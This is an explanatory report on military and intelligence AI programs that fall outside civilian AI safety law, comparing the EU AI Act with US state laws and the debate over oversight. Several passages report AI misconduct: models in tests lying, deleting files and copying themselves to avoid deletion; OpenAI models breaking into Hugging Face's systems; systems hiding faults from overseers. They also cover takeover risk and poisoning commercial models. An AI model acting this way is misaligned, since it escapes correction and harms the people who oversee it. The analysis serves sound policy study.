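# Military and intelligence AI programs outside civilian AI safety regulation

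## What civilian AI safety law requires and where military AI stands

Civilian AI safety laws require developers or users of artificial intelligence to assess, disclose or reduce its risks under the supervision of a non-military public authority. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have such laws. They cover the most capable general-purpose AI models but mostly exclude military, defense and intelligence work. Armed forces use many of the same models as civilians.

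When OpenAI releases a new model to the public through ChatGPT, it has duties under California law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, requires a developer of OpenAI's size to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By release day, the developer must also publish a report on the model that includes summaries of its risk assessments. If it discovers a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone, it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

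The same model can also run on a classified network, a government network for secret information that people without clearance cannot enter. The US Department of Defense has agreed to this with OpenAI and seven other companies for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. (The Department of War is the same ministry. President Trump rebranded it by executive order in 2025, but only Congress can change the legal name.) OpenAI must still provide the plan and incident reports that California requires, because those duties fall on whoever trained the model. The department did not train the model, so it has no such duties to California and need not publish how it tests the model, what it uses the model for or what went wrong.

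The company's own legal duties are also weaker on classified networks. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer probably discovers fewer incidents on a network where the customer controls access.

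The Pentagon uses commercial AI on a large scale. GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI, opened in December 2025 to a workforce of more than 3 million. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 1.3 million people had used it after five months. By September it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

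GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified work, which the department labels Impact Level 5. The agreements with the eight companies cover the next two levels. Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Impact Level 7 holds information classified above that. Frontier models were on classified systems before those agreements. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of classified work had already moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' models after a dispute over limits on use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael saying that users of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

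### What the laws require

The state laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability. California sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, counting both the original run and any later training that materially changes the model. Most of the stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the California statute as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced systems. The New York and Illinois laws are similar.

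California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

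A developer's main duty is to write and publish a framework for dealing with such risks. The framework has to describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from theft, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. California does not approve the framework before a release. The company writes its own rules and faces a fine if it breaks them. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that this kind of transparency is not enough. A military program outside the state laws therefore mostly escapes disclosure requirements that critics already consider too weak.

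California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Developers must report this even if no one has been hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

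The laws differ more on deadlines, outside checks and fines, according to the European Commission's account of its own powers and a comparison of the state laws by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
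| Illinois | 72 hours | Independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" | The regulator can demand access to the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. The audit that Illinois requires is new in US state law. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. It must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

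Whistleblower rules protect the employees most likely to notice problems first. In California, an AI developer may not punish an employee responsible for managing safety risks who reports a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections apply only to developers' employees, so they don't cover a soldier or intelligence analyst who sees the same model misbehave on a government network.

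State attorneys general enforce the state laws. In California and Illinois, only they can sue for the penalties, although a Californian whistleblower can sue over retaliation. The EU gives its regulator more power. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or tampering. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has been able to request information, examine a model, require a provider to reduce a risk and have the model withdrawn from the market. Providers must address risks including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI will take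 effect in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Civilian control is not civilian regulation

Civilian control of the military means that elected or appointed civilians command the armed forces, which does not by itself give a democracy civilian oversight of its military AI. The American AI build-up is a clear example of civilian control. In its announcement of the classified-network agreements, the department describes its course as mandated by President Trump and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth.

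But a chain of command passes on whatever its civilian leaders want, and they may want speed. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) quotes the department's AI Acceleration Strategy, which rests on the premise that "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. The strategy also puts the budgets of exercises under review if they don't make meaningful use of AI. Because no regulator oversees these decisions, an officer who follows the strategy can respect civilian control and still adopt AI faster than a cautious regulator might allow.

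Under regulation, the body that judges a system's risks is separate from the body that wants the system, a separation that civilian control of the military does not require. A program without outside regulation is not necessarily reckless, since a president could order strict testing and armed forces have their own safety rules, but its safety depends on the same people who answer for its military results. According to Wilson Sonsini, an executive order of June 2026 directs the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, among others, to take a more active role in managing AI risks, mainly through voluntary work with private companies. For these agencies, helping to manage the risks of other organizations' AI is quite different from answering to an outside authority for their own.

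### Three kinds of uncovered program

An uncovered program is an AI program that no civilian AI safety regulation reaches. The term covers three different situations, and the public knows less about what is happening in some than in others.

A military may use a commercial model more or less as the company sells it. Civilian AI safety law then still covers the model's developer, though not the military program. The company has assessed the model for its civilian customers, and millions of users and a few regulators have a chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in the public version. But outsiders can't see the military use, including the data, tools and decisions that people connect to the model.

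A military may instead use a commercial model altered for it. OpenAI announced a "custom ChatGPT" for the department in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and the product now on the portal is called ChatGPT Mil. Customizing can mean putting an unchanged model in a secure setting with a new interface. It can also mean removing some of the model's refusals or training it further on military material. After further training, the public version's safety test results may no longer hold for the model personnel use. California requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified frontier model, so an altered model is not automatically exempt, but the exceptions for federal work apply here too.

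The state may also train a model itself, in which case there is no supplier with a published framework and no civilian version in which the public could discover a fault. Israel's targeting tools Lavender and Habsora suggest how little outsiders might know about such a model. According to Sullivan, they helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, while their accuracy remains unknown and disputed. They are an imperfect example because Sullivan does not say who built them, and a tool for picking targets is very different from a general-purpose frontier model.

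### The question of correction

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting with little human direction. An agent might check stocks, compare suppliers and place a supply order, whereas a chatbot would only draft the order when asked. People use the word "agent" loosely. The Department of Defense counts hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, yet one official complained to Vincent in September 2026 of being unable to build agents there.

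Takeover risk is the risk that capable AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), argues that power would often be useful to AI systems that can plan and understand the world strategically, whatever their goals. If developers fail to give such systems the right goals, some may seek power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later. Carlsmith stresses that these are one person's rough judgments.

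An AI system that seeks power may not keep it, because people may notice that it is dangerous and fix, restrict or stop it before the harm is irreversible. This correction would be easy in some cases, such as Carlsmith's imagined example of a laboratory that catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith thinks correction might well be enough, but is not sure. One risk factor Carlsmith lists is that some actors may lack the market, regulatory and liability pressures that restrain others.

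Arguments that society will correct dangerous AI in time usually picture a company that faces customer complaints, court-awarded damages and regulators who can demand an explanation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, say military AI needs its own analysis. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that the ordinary checks are weaker for military AI. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but classification can hide a military system's errors, and the state secrets privilege can keep them out of court. Most of Sullivan's evidence concerns mistaken targets and wasted money, not AI systems that seek power, so it does not settle whether correction would fail in the most serious cases. It is also unclear whether programs outside civilian regulation undermine the argument that dangerous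 AI will be corrected in time, or whether the danger would show up first in the regulated models that both these programs and the public often use.

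## Three views of the military exemption

Critics of the military exemption think it leaves the most dangerous uses of AI with the least scrutiny. Defenders think the gap is small, because armed forces have their own rules and civilian law already covers the companies that supply them. A third group wants security agencies to oversee the most dangerous AI, including models that private companies build for civilians.

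The camps overlap. Some defenders of the exemption are as wary as its critics of putting today's language models in weapons, and the best-known advocate of a government AI project doubts the government would run it competently.

### Critics: the highest stakes get the least scrutiny

Much of the critics' case appears in *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. They argue that policymakers have worried about the wrong military uses. Debate about dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military purposes, has centered on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and pick targets, and errors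 in these uses can kill civilians.

Khlaaf and colleagues mainly cite the Israeli targeting tools Lavender and Habsora, which they see as a precedent for acting on error-prone predictions. They also found companies proposing general-purpose commercial models for similar work. Primer Technologies, a defense contractor, advertised a system that would automatically write targeting reports from public sources.

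The focus on weapons of mass destruction also shaped which models the rules covered. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required reports only on models above the training threshold that California later adopted. Almost no model passed that threshold in 2024, so the order effectively exempted the models that militaries were then using. This objection has weakened now that state laws cover the largest developers. But Khlaaf and colleagues also point out that a military can build a model for a single task that could be deadly without coming near the threshold.

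They also argue that commercial models bring their weaknesses into weapons and intelligence work. AI companies train models on material from across the web and on feedback from large numbers of workers. An adversary could give a model a hidden fault by planting material for it to learn from or by recruiting one of the workers. Engineers of military systems normally guard against this with traceability, which means keeping records of everything that went into a system, but nobody can trace a commercial model that thoroughly. Companies also train models on personal information, and attackers can extract some of it by questioning the model, so an enemy could use a commercial product to find people.

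Khlaaf and colleagues would require traceability for military AI, and they suggest that governments may have to separate military systems from commercial models entirely. They concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes. Separating them would also remove one of the few ways civilian law now reaches military AI, which is through the commercial supplier.

Khlaaf and Myers West went further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", or replacing the established methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones that let militaries adopt AI sooner. They argue that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks helps justify the lower standards. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* adds that there is no evidence that military AI meets even rudimentary principles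 of safety engineering. In 2026, after Anthropic had called its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, Khlaaf replied that, if so, they are also too unreliable to advise commanders, because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a paper by AI researchers, makes the more technical demand that regulators judge military systems by how they behave, whatever their makers intended. For example, a targeting model trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and the fault may go unnoticed until soldiers rely on it.

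In Europe, critics focused on the scope of the EU's exemption. While governments were negotiating the AI Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* that nobody can say in advance which systems serve only national security, because developers won't build one tool for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat. The Act's requirements are also modest, mostly that a system be accurate, robust and secure and work as its makers specified. ECNL said that exempting security agencies from them risks putting unreliable systems into extremely sensitive settings. It accepted a narrow exemption for military operations but wanted governments to show that each national security exemption was necessary and proportionate. The final Act kept a general exemption for national security.

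Statewatch's *Automating Authority* deals more with police and border agencies than with armies, but it suggests how such exemptions come about. An informal group of senior police officers lobbied out of public view to weaken the Act's safeguards. According to a document Statewatch obtained, this lobbying led to "important changes in the Council position", meaning the position of the national governments.

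Military systems may also enter civilian use. In Raluca Besliu's *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says that checking a system only when it reaches the civilian market is too late. By then regulators can't fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model.

People who worry about takeover risk object to secret programs because too few people would be checking the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo expects the company that first builds it to keep it secret for months but to tell the White House, partly to protect itself, since a president who knows the secret would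 see a whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe. Officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak.

Kokotajlo argues that some alignment failures are fairly benign because the system does nothing to stop people from finding and fixing the fault, but that in other cases the system tries to keep them from noticing. Once AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo therefore wants companies to publish their safety arguments and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally.

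Kokotajlo once thought openness would speed up a dangerous race, but now believes rivals are racing anyway and will learn most secrets by spying. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo is describing a company project with White House backing, and isn't confident about the forecast. If the forecast is right, the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a project on a classified network that no civilian regulator may inspect.

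### Defenders: armed forces want AI that works

The official European case for the exemption rests partly on the division of power between the EU and its member states. When the Council of the EU widened the draft exemption to cover national security, it cited the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states alone. For military AI, it argued instead that armed forces are subject to public international law, which it called "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military activities. ECNL quotes these reasons and contests them, citing a ruling by the EU's highest court that a national security purpose is not enough by itself to free a government from EU law. The United States has a similar division of power, since defense belongs to the federal government and not to the states that have passed AI safety laws.

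Defense scholars put more weight on incentives. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, oversaw the office in Biden's Department of Defense that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that militaries want their systems to work, and that a system with large safety flaws does not work well. Many predictions of nuclear disaster assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. For example, anyone who fears a fully automated system for detecting missile attacks has to explain why a military would build one, since leaders want to keep control over escalation. Modern militaries also test new systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in critical American systems.

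Horowitz made the case more bluntly to the podcaster Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, arguing that soldiers have a strong incentive to make sure their weapons are reliable because their lives depend on it. About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can pick out and fire on incoming missiles by itself. The law of war also applies to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, and a person remains responsible for each use of force. These duties do not depend on AI policy, so an administration cannot remove them by changing that policy.

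Horowitz and Khlaaf agree more about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Horowitz agrees with Anthropic that large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons, but doubts that a weapon using one would pass the Pentagon's own review. Khlaaf has much less confidence in the standards that militaries and AI companies now apply.

Schneider asked what good the legal rules do if a defense secretary ignores them and no inspector general is left to object. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon would then be breaking the law, which might be a reason not to do business with it at all but would not be a problem specific to AI. That answer is fair about weapons but less reassuring about regulation, since one purpose of an outside regulator is to catch an organization that breaks its own rules.

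Horowitz worries most about senior leaders. Training and standard procedures govern how soldiers operate a weapon, but they do not necessarily apply to a senior official who consults an AI system about what to attack. That official may know little about AI and trust it too much. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people are especially likely to overestimate how well a technology works when it is new.

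Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also expects armed forces to want rules for AI so that their weapons "function as intended on the battlefield" (*Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, CNAS, 2026). In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because automation kept its operators from understanding what it was doing. After the second shootdown, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre presents this as a warning about automation, but it also shows an armed force correcting a dangerous system without a civilian regulator. However, the fault was hard to miss, and the military acted only after losing a second aircraft.

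Scharre is less sure about newer AI. In tests, models have lied, deleted files and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. A model that secretly worked against its users would be a new kind of insider threat, and militaries would need new ways to test and monitor for it. Scharre supports the Pentagon's push for speed but says its methods for ensuring AI is trustworthy will have to catch up.

European defenders of the exemption also point to existing rules. Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, told Besliu that defense systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". The companies that supply frontier models also keep their civilian duties, so some assessment of a model happens before soldiers use it.

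### Security agencies as overseers

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known early case for putting the government in charge. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner mainly argues that this will happen, because officials will not leave superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to a startup once they realize it could decide a war. He also thinks they would be right to step in.

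Much of the argument is about theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect them against the full force of Chinese espionage. That would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure facilities and physical defense of the data centers. Theft matters for safety as well as rivalry, because if another country steals a dangerous model, that country decides how carefully to use it and the original developer's precautions no longer matter.

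A private company with superintelligence would also hold military power, perhaps enough for its chief executive to overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner would rather trust the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained the American state. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

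Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but expects AI systems to start automating AI research, after which the situation could change every week. Safety tests on a new model might give ambiguous results just as intelligence reports arrived that China had stolen the previous one. Someone would have to decide quickly whether to delay the next training run by three months. A government project with a clear lead could accept the delay, whereas private companies would have to coordinate with their competitors.

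Aschenbrenner imagines the project as a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, which need not mean nationalization. Their relationship would be like the Pentagon's with Boeing. Congress would fund the project and the Senate would confirm key officials, whereas even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner still isn't confident that the government would be competent. It began its atomic research slowly, giving the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 after months of waiting.

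Jeremie and Edouard Harris developed the case in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. They conclude that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party). A researcher at one company told them of a running joke that it was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did. US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so Harris and Harris think that Beijing may at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest advances. Many of their sources are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted, so the strongest claims are hard to check.

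Harris and Harris also say that superintelligence may be impossible to control, whoever owns it. Even if a government could control it, they argue, the project would concentrate power in a way that traditional checks and balances cannot handle. They want safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use the technology alone. Their proposal therefore requires oversight of the overseers themselves, but they do not say how to combine this with the speed they also want.

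By 2026 a milder version of this view had become American policy. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, directs the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Models that are capable enough are classed as "covered frontier models". The order asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before wider release, but the review is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. The America First Policy Institute wants disclosure to cover systems at any stage of development, including unreleased ones.

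Publishing such tests would help attackers by showing them which attacks most worry the NSA. But keeping the tests secret stops outsiders from judging whether they are any good. In October, President Trump moved oversight further toward the intelligence agencies by naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

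The government has shown that it can act fast. On June 12, three days after Anthropic publicly released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and a related one, Claude Mythos 5. The department cited national security, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes this as strong-arming, and notes that Anthropic made only vague statements about what had changed technically. The public therefore does not know how much safer the models became.

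OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has considered going further. In March 2026 he mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Many objections to a government project concern power. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar find it very unclear whether a single project would be better than several, but they tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. They also argue that it might reduce racing less than people expect, since teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow down separate companies. Adam Thierer rejects government control outright in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological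 revolution brings similar demands for central management. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns against drawing the wrong lessons from Anthropic's release of Mythos.

Some people would accept a government AI project outside the security agencies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AGI could lead to a world government, that is a reason to prefer a temporary project run by a coalition of democracies. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

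Other critics fear the effect on rival countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a US project would probably alarm them, although having fewer developers might make it easier to halt AI development later. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. States would race because they assume the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but a system powerful enough to provide one would also do the most damage if its makers lost control of it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on research into why great powers fail to deal with existential threats, and finds the same dangerous emphasis on national security in Aschenbrenner's essays.

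Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both expect AGI soon and expect the White House to be involved. They agree that outsiders should not get model weights. Aschenbrenner would rely on a small, closely vetted team to judge whether a model is safe, while Kokotajlo wants thousands of outside researchers to study it and the public to be able to criticize the people in charge.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on questions of law and fact:

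1. How much do EU and US state laws leave out? Critics see a wide gap, while defenders stress the duties that AI companies keep.
2. Could US states regulate defense AI under the Constitution even if they wanted to?
3. Do military uses involve general, autonomous agents, which raise takeover risk, or mostly chatbots and narrow targeting tools?
4. Will governments train frontier models themselves?
5. Can a supplier such as Anthropic hold a military to limits on how it uses AI?
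6. How strict are the rules that militaries set for their own AI, and can an administration easily change or ignore them?
7. Can military safety culture, including the system that keeps nuclear weapons under control, replace an outside regulator?
8. Does classification prevent theft at an acceptable price, or does it hide the failures from which people need to learn?
9. How much harm could one uncovered program do before anyone corrected it?

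## How the EU AI Act and other laws exempt military and security AI

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act contains the exemption for military and security AI. It excludes areas outside the scope of EU law, which mostly restates an existing limit, since the EU has only the powers its treaties give it. It also protects member states' powers over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with the work, including a company hired to help its intelligence service. Finally, it exempts AI systems to the extent that a public body or private company sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

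The exemption for AI systems matters most in practice. It depends on how a system is used, because the Act's text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, limits the exemption with the words "where and in so far". The same software can therefore be exempt when an army uses it and regulated when the police do. The exemption also covers systems that run outside the EU and only send their output there, such as an ally's software that analyzes satellite images for a European army.

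Recital 24 of the Act covers AI systems whose purposes change or mix. Recitals, which introduce and explain a law, guide courts in reading it but create no duties by themselves. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a military system comes under the Act as soon as someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, and that user must make sure it complies. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply from the start, though an army can still use the system for its own exempt work. An army's use of a product made for civilians is also exempt.

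The word "exclusively" restricts sellers more than armies, because a company is exempt only if it sells the system solely for exempt purposes, while an army is exempt whenever its own purpose qualifies. Some purposes are hard to classify. In 2022, ECNL asked whether soldiers who use facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission are acting for a military purpose. A recital in the final Act names humanitarian work as a purpose the Act covers but doesn't mention peacekeeping.

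### How national security entered the text

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of that year, proposed adding national security to the exemption. France then pressed hard to keep it there. At a meeting of ambassadors in November 2022, France's representative said the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position.

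The European Parliament resisted the Council's wording, and in November 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, told the other governments that Parliament seemed to have no room to accept it. Spain suggested splitting the text in two, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). National security would appear only in the part that protected the states' powers, and the outright exemption would cover only military and defense systems. In the final talks, the Council put forward a text of this kind, which Henning published in full in *The Member States’ Wish List*. Key4biz's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) describes the same split in its summary of the December 2023 deal.

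The Act adopted in 2024 puts national security back in the outright exemption. Under the earlier split version, a government would probably have had to argue that applying the Act to a particular system interfered with its national security powers, and a court could have tested that argument. Under the final version, the Act doesn't cover a system used only for national security, even when a contractor operates it. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

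### A drone lent to the border police

Suppose a company builds a surveillance drone and sells it only to a European army. The drone's software detects people on the ground and follows them. The software is exempt, so the company can skip the conformity assessment, in which the maker of a high-risk system shows that it meets the Act's requirements. The army then lends some drones to the border police for a summer to look for people crossing away from official checkpoints.

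The Act covers the software from the first day of the loan, and the border police must ensure that it complies. It would very likely count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that detect, recognize or identify people in border control. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect a repurposed military system to need the full set of high-risk checks, but ask what guarantees that anyone will carry them out.

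The police would struggle to do so even if they tried, because they did not build the software and the company may have trained it on secret data. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX told Besliu that military systems trained on classified or skewed data might fail EU standards when reused for civilian work.

The date of the loan matters too. Most high-risk duties for border control start in December 2027, so a loan in the summer of 2027 would bring the drones under the Act before most of the relevant requirements applied. EU lawmakers had originally chosen August 2026. They postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. One reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated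 in October 2026, gives these dates:

- February 2, 2025: the general provisions, including Article 2, and the first bans on certain uses of AI
- August 2, 2025: duties for general-purpose models
- August 2, 2026: most other rules, and enforcement of the duties for models
- December 2, 2026: the bans that the omnibus added, which concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material
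- December 2, 2027: rules for high-risk uses such as law enforcement and border control
- August 2, 2028: rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products

The high-risk rules, once they apply, are also less strict for police and border agencies. If the drones identified faces, for example, two people would normally have to confirm each match before anyone acted on it, but national law can waive this requirement for border control.

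If the company had offered the drone to police forces from the start, the company itself would have had to make the software comply with the Act. If soldiers flew the drones on behalf of the border police, the Act would still apply, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the flights, not on who carries them out. But if the government said that a hostile neighbor was sending saboteurs across the border, it could claim that the flights served national security, and the drones might then remain exempt despite the loan.

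### Does the exemption reach general-purpose models?

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems but does not mention AI models. A model is the trained mathematical core, and it becomes a system when someone adds the parts people need to use it, such as an interface. According to the European Commission, an AI agent usually involves both, so both sets of rules can apply to it. The distinction matters for takeover risk because the Act addresses loss of control through its duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties start at about 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

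When an army uses a model that its developer also sells to civilians in the EU, the developer most likely keeps its duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, even if the army's chatbot built on that model is exempt. The military exemption covers only "AI systems", while lawmakers wrote "AI systems or AI models" in the exemptions for scientific research and for development before a product's release. The developer's duties also begin when it places the model on the EU market, and gaining a military customer later does not end them.

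The strongest counterargument relies on the Act's protection for national security powers, which is not limited to systems. If the AI Office demanded records of an incident on a defense ministry's classified network, or ordered a company to withdraw a model the ministry relied on, the government could reply that the Act must not affect its national security powers "in any event". That would be a serious objection to those demands, but a poor reason to exempt the company from duties it owes because of its civilian customers.

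The Commission has begun to use its powers over models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. If a similar incident happened on a European military network, the company's duty to report it could conflict with the government's wish to keep it secret.

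A model made only for an army is a harder case. A contractor that trains one and installs it on a European ministry's servers has arguably placed it on the market. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's examples of doing so include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models never released publicly. Andrš was writing after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal research model played the largest confirmed part in the break-in.

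However, it would be strange to regulate a model that exists only to run an exempt military system. In Recital 24, the lawmakers kept the Council's argument that international law is better suited to military activities, and that reasoning applies to the model as much as to the rest of the system. The purpose of the exemption therefore favors leaving the contractor out, even though the wording favors covering it.

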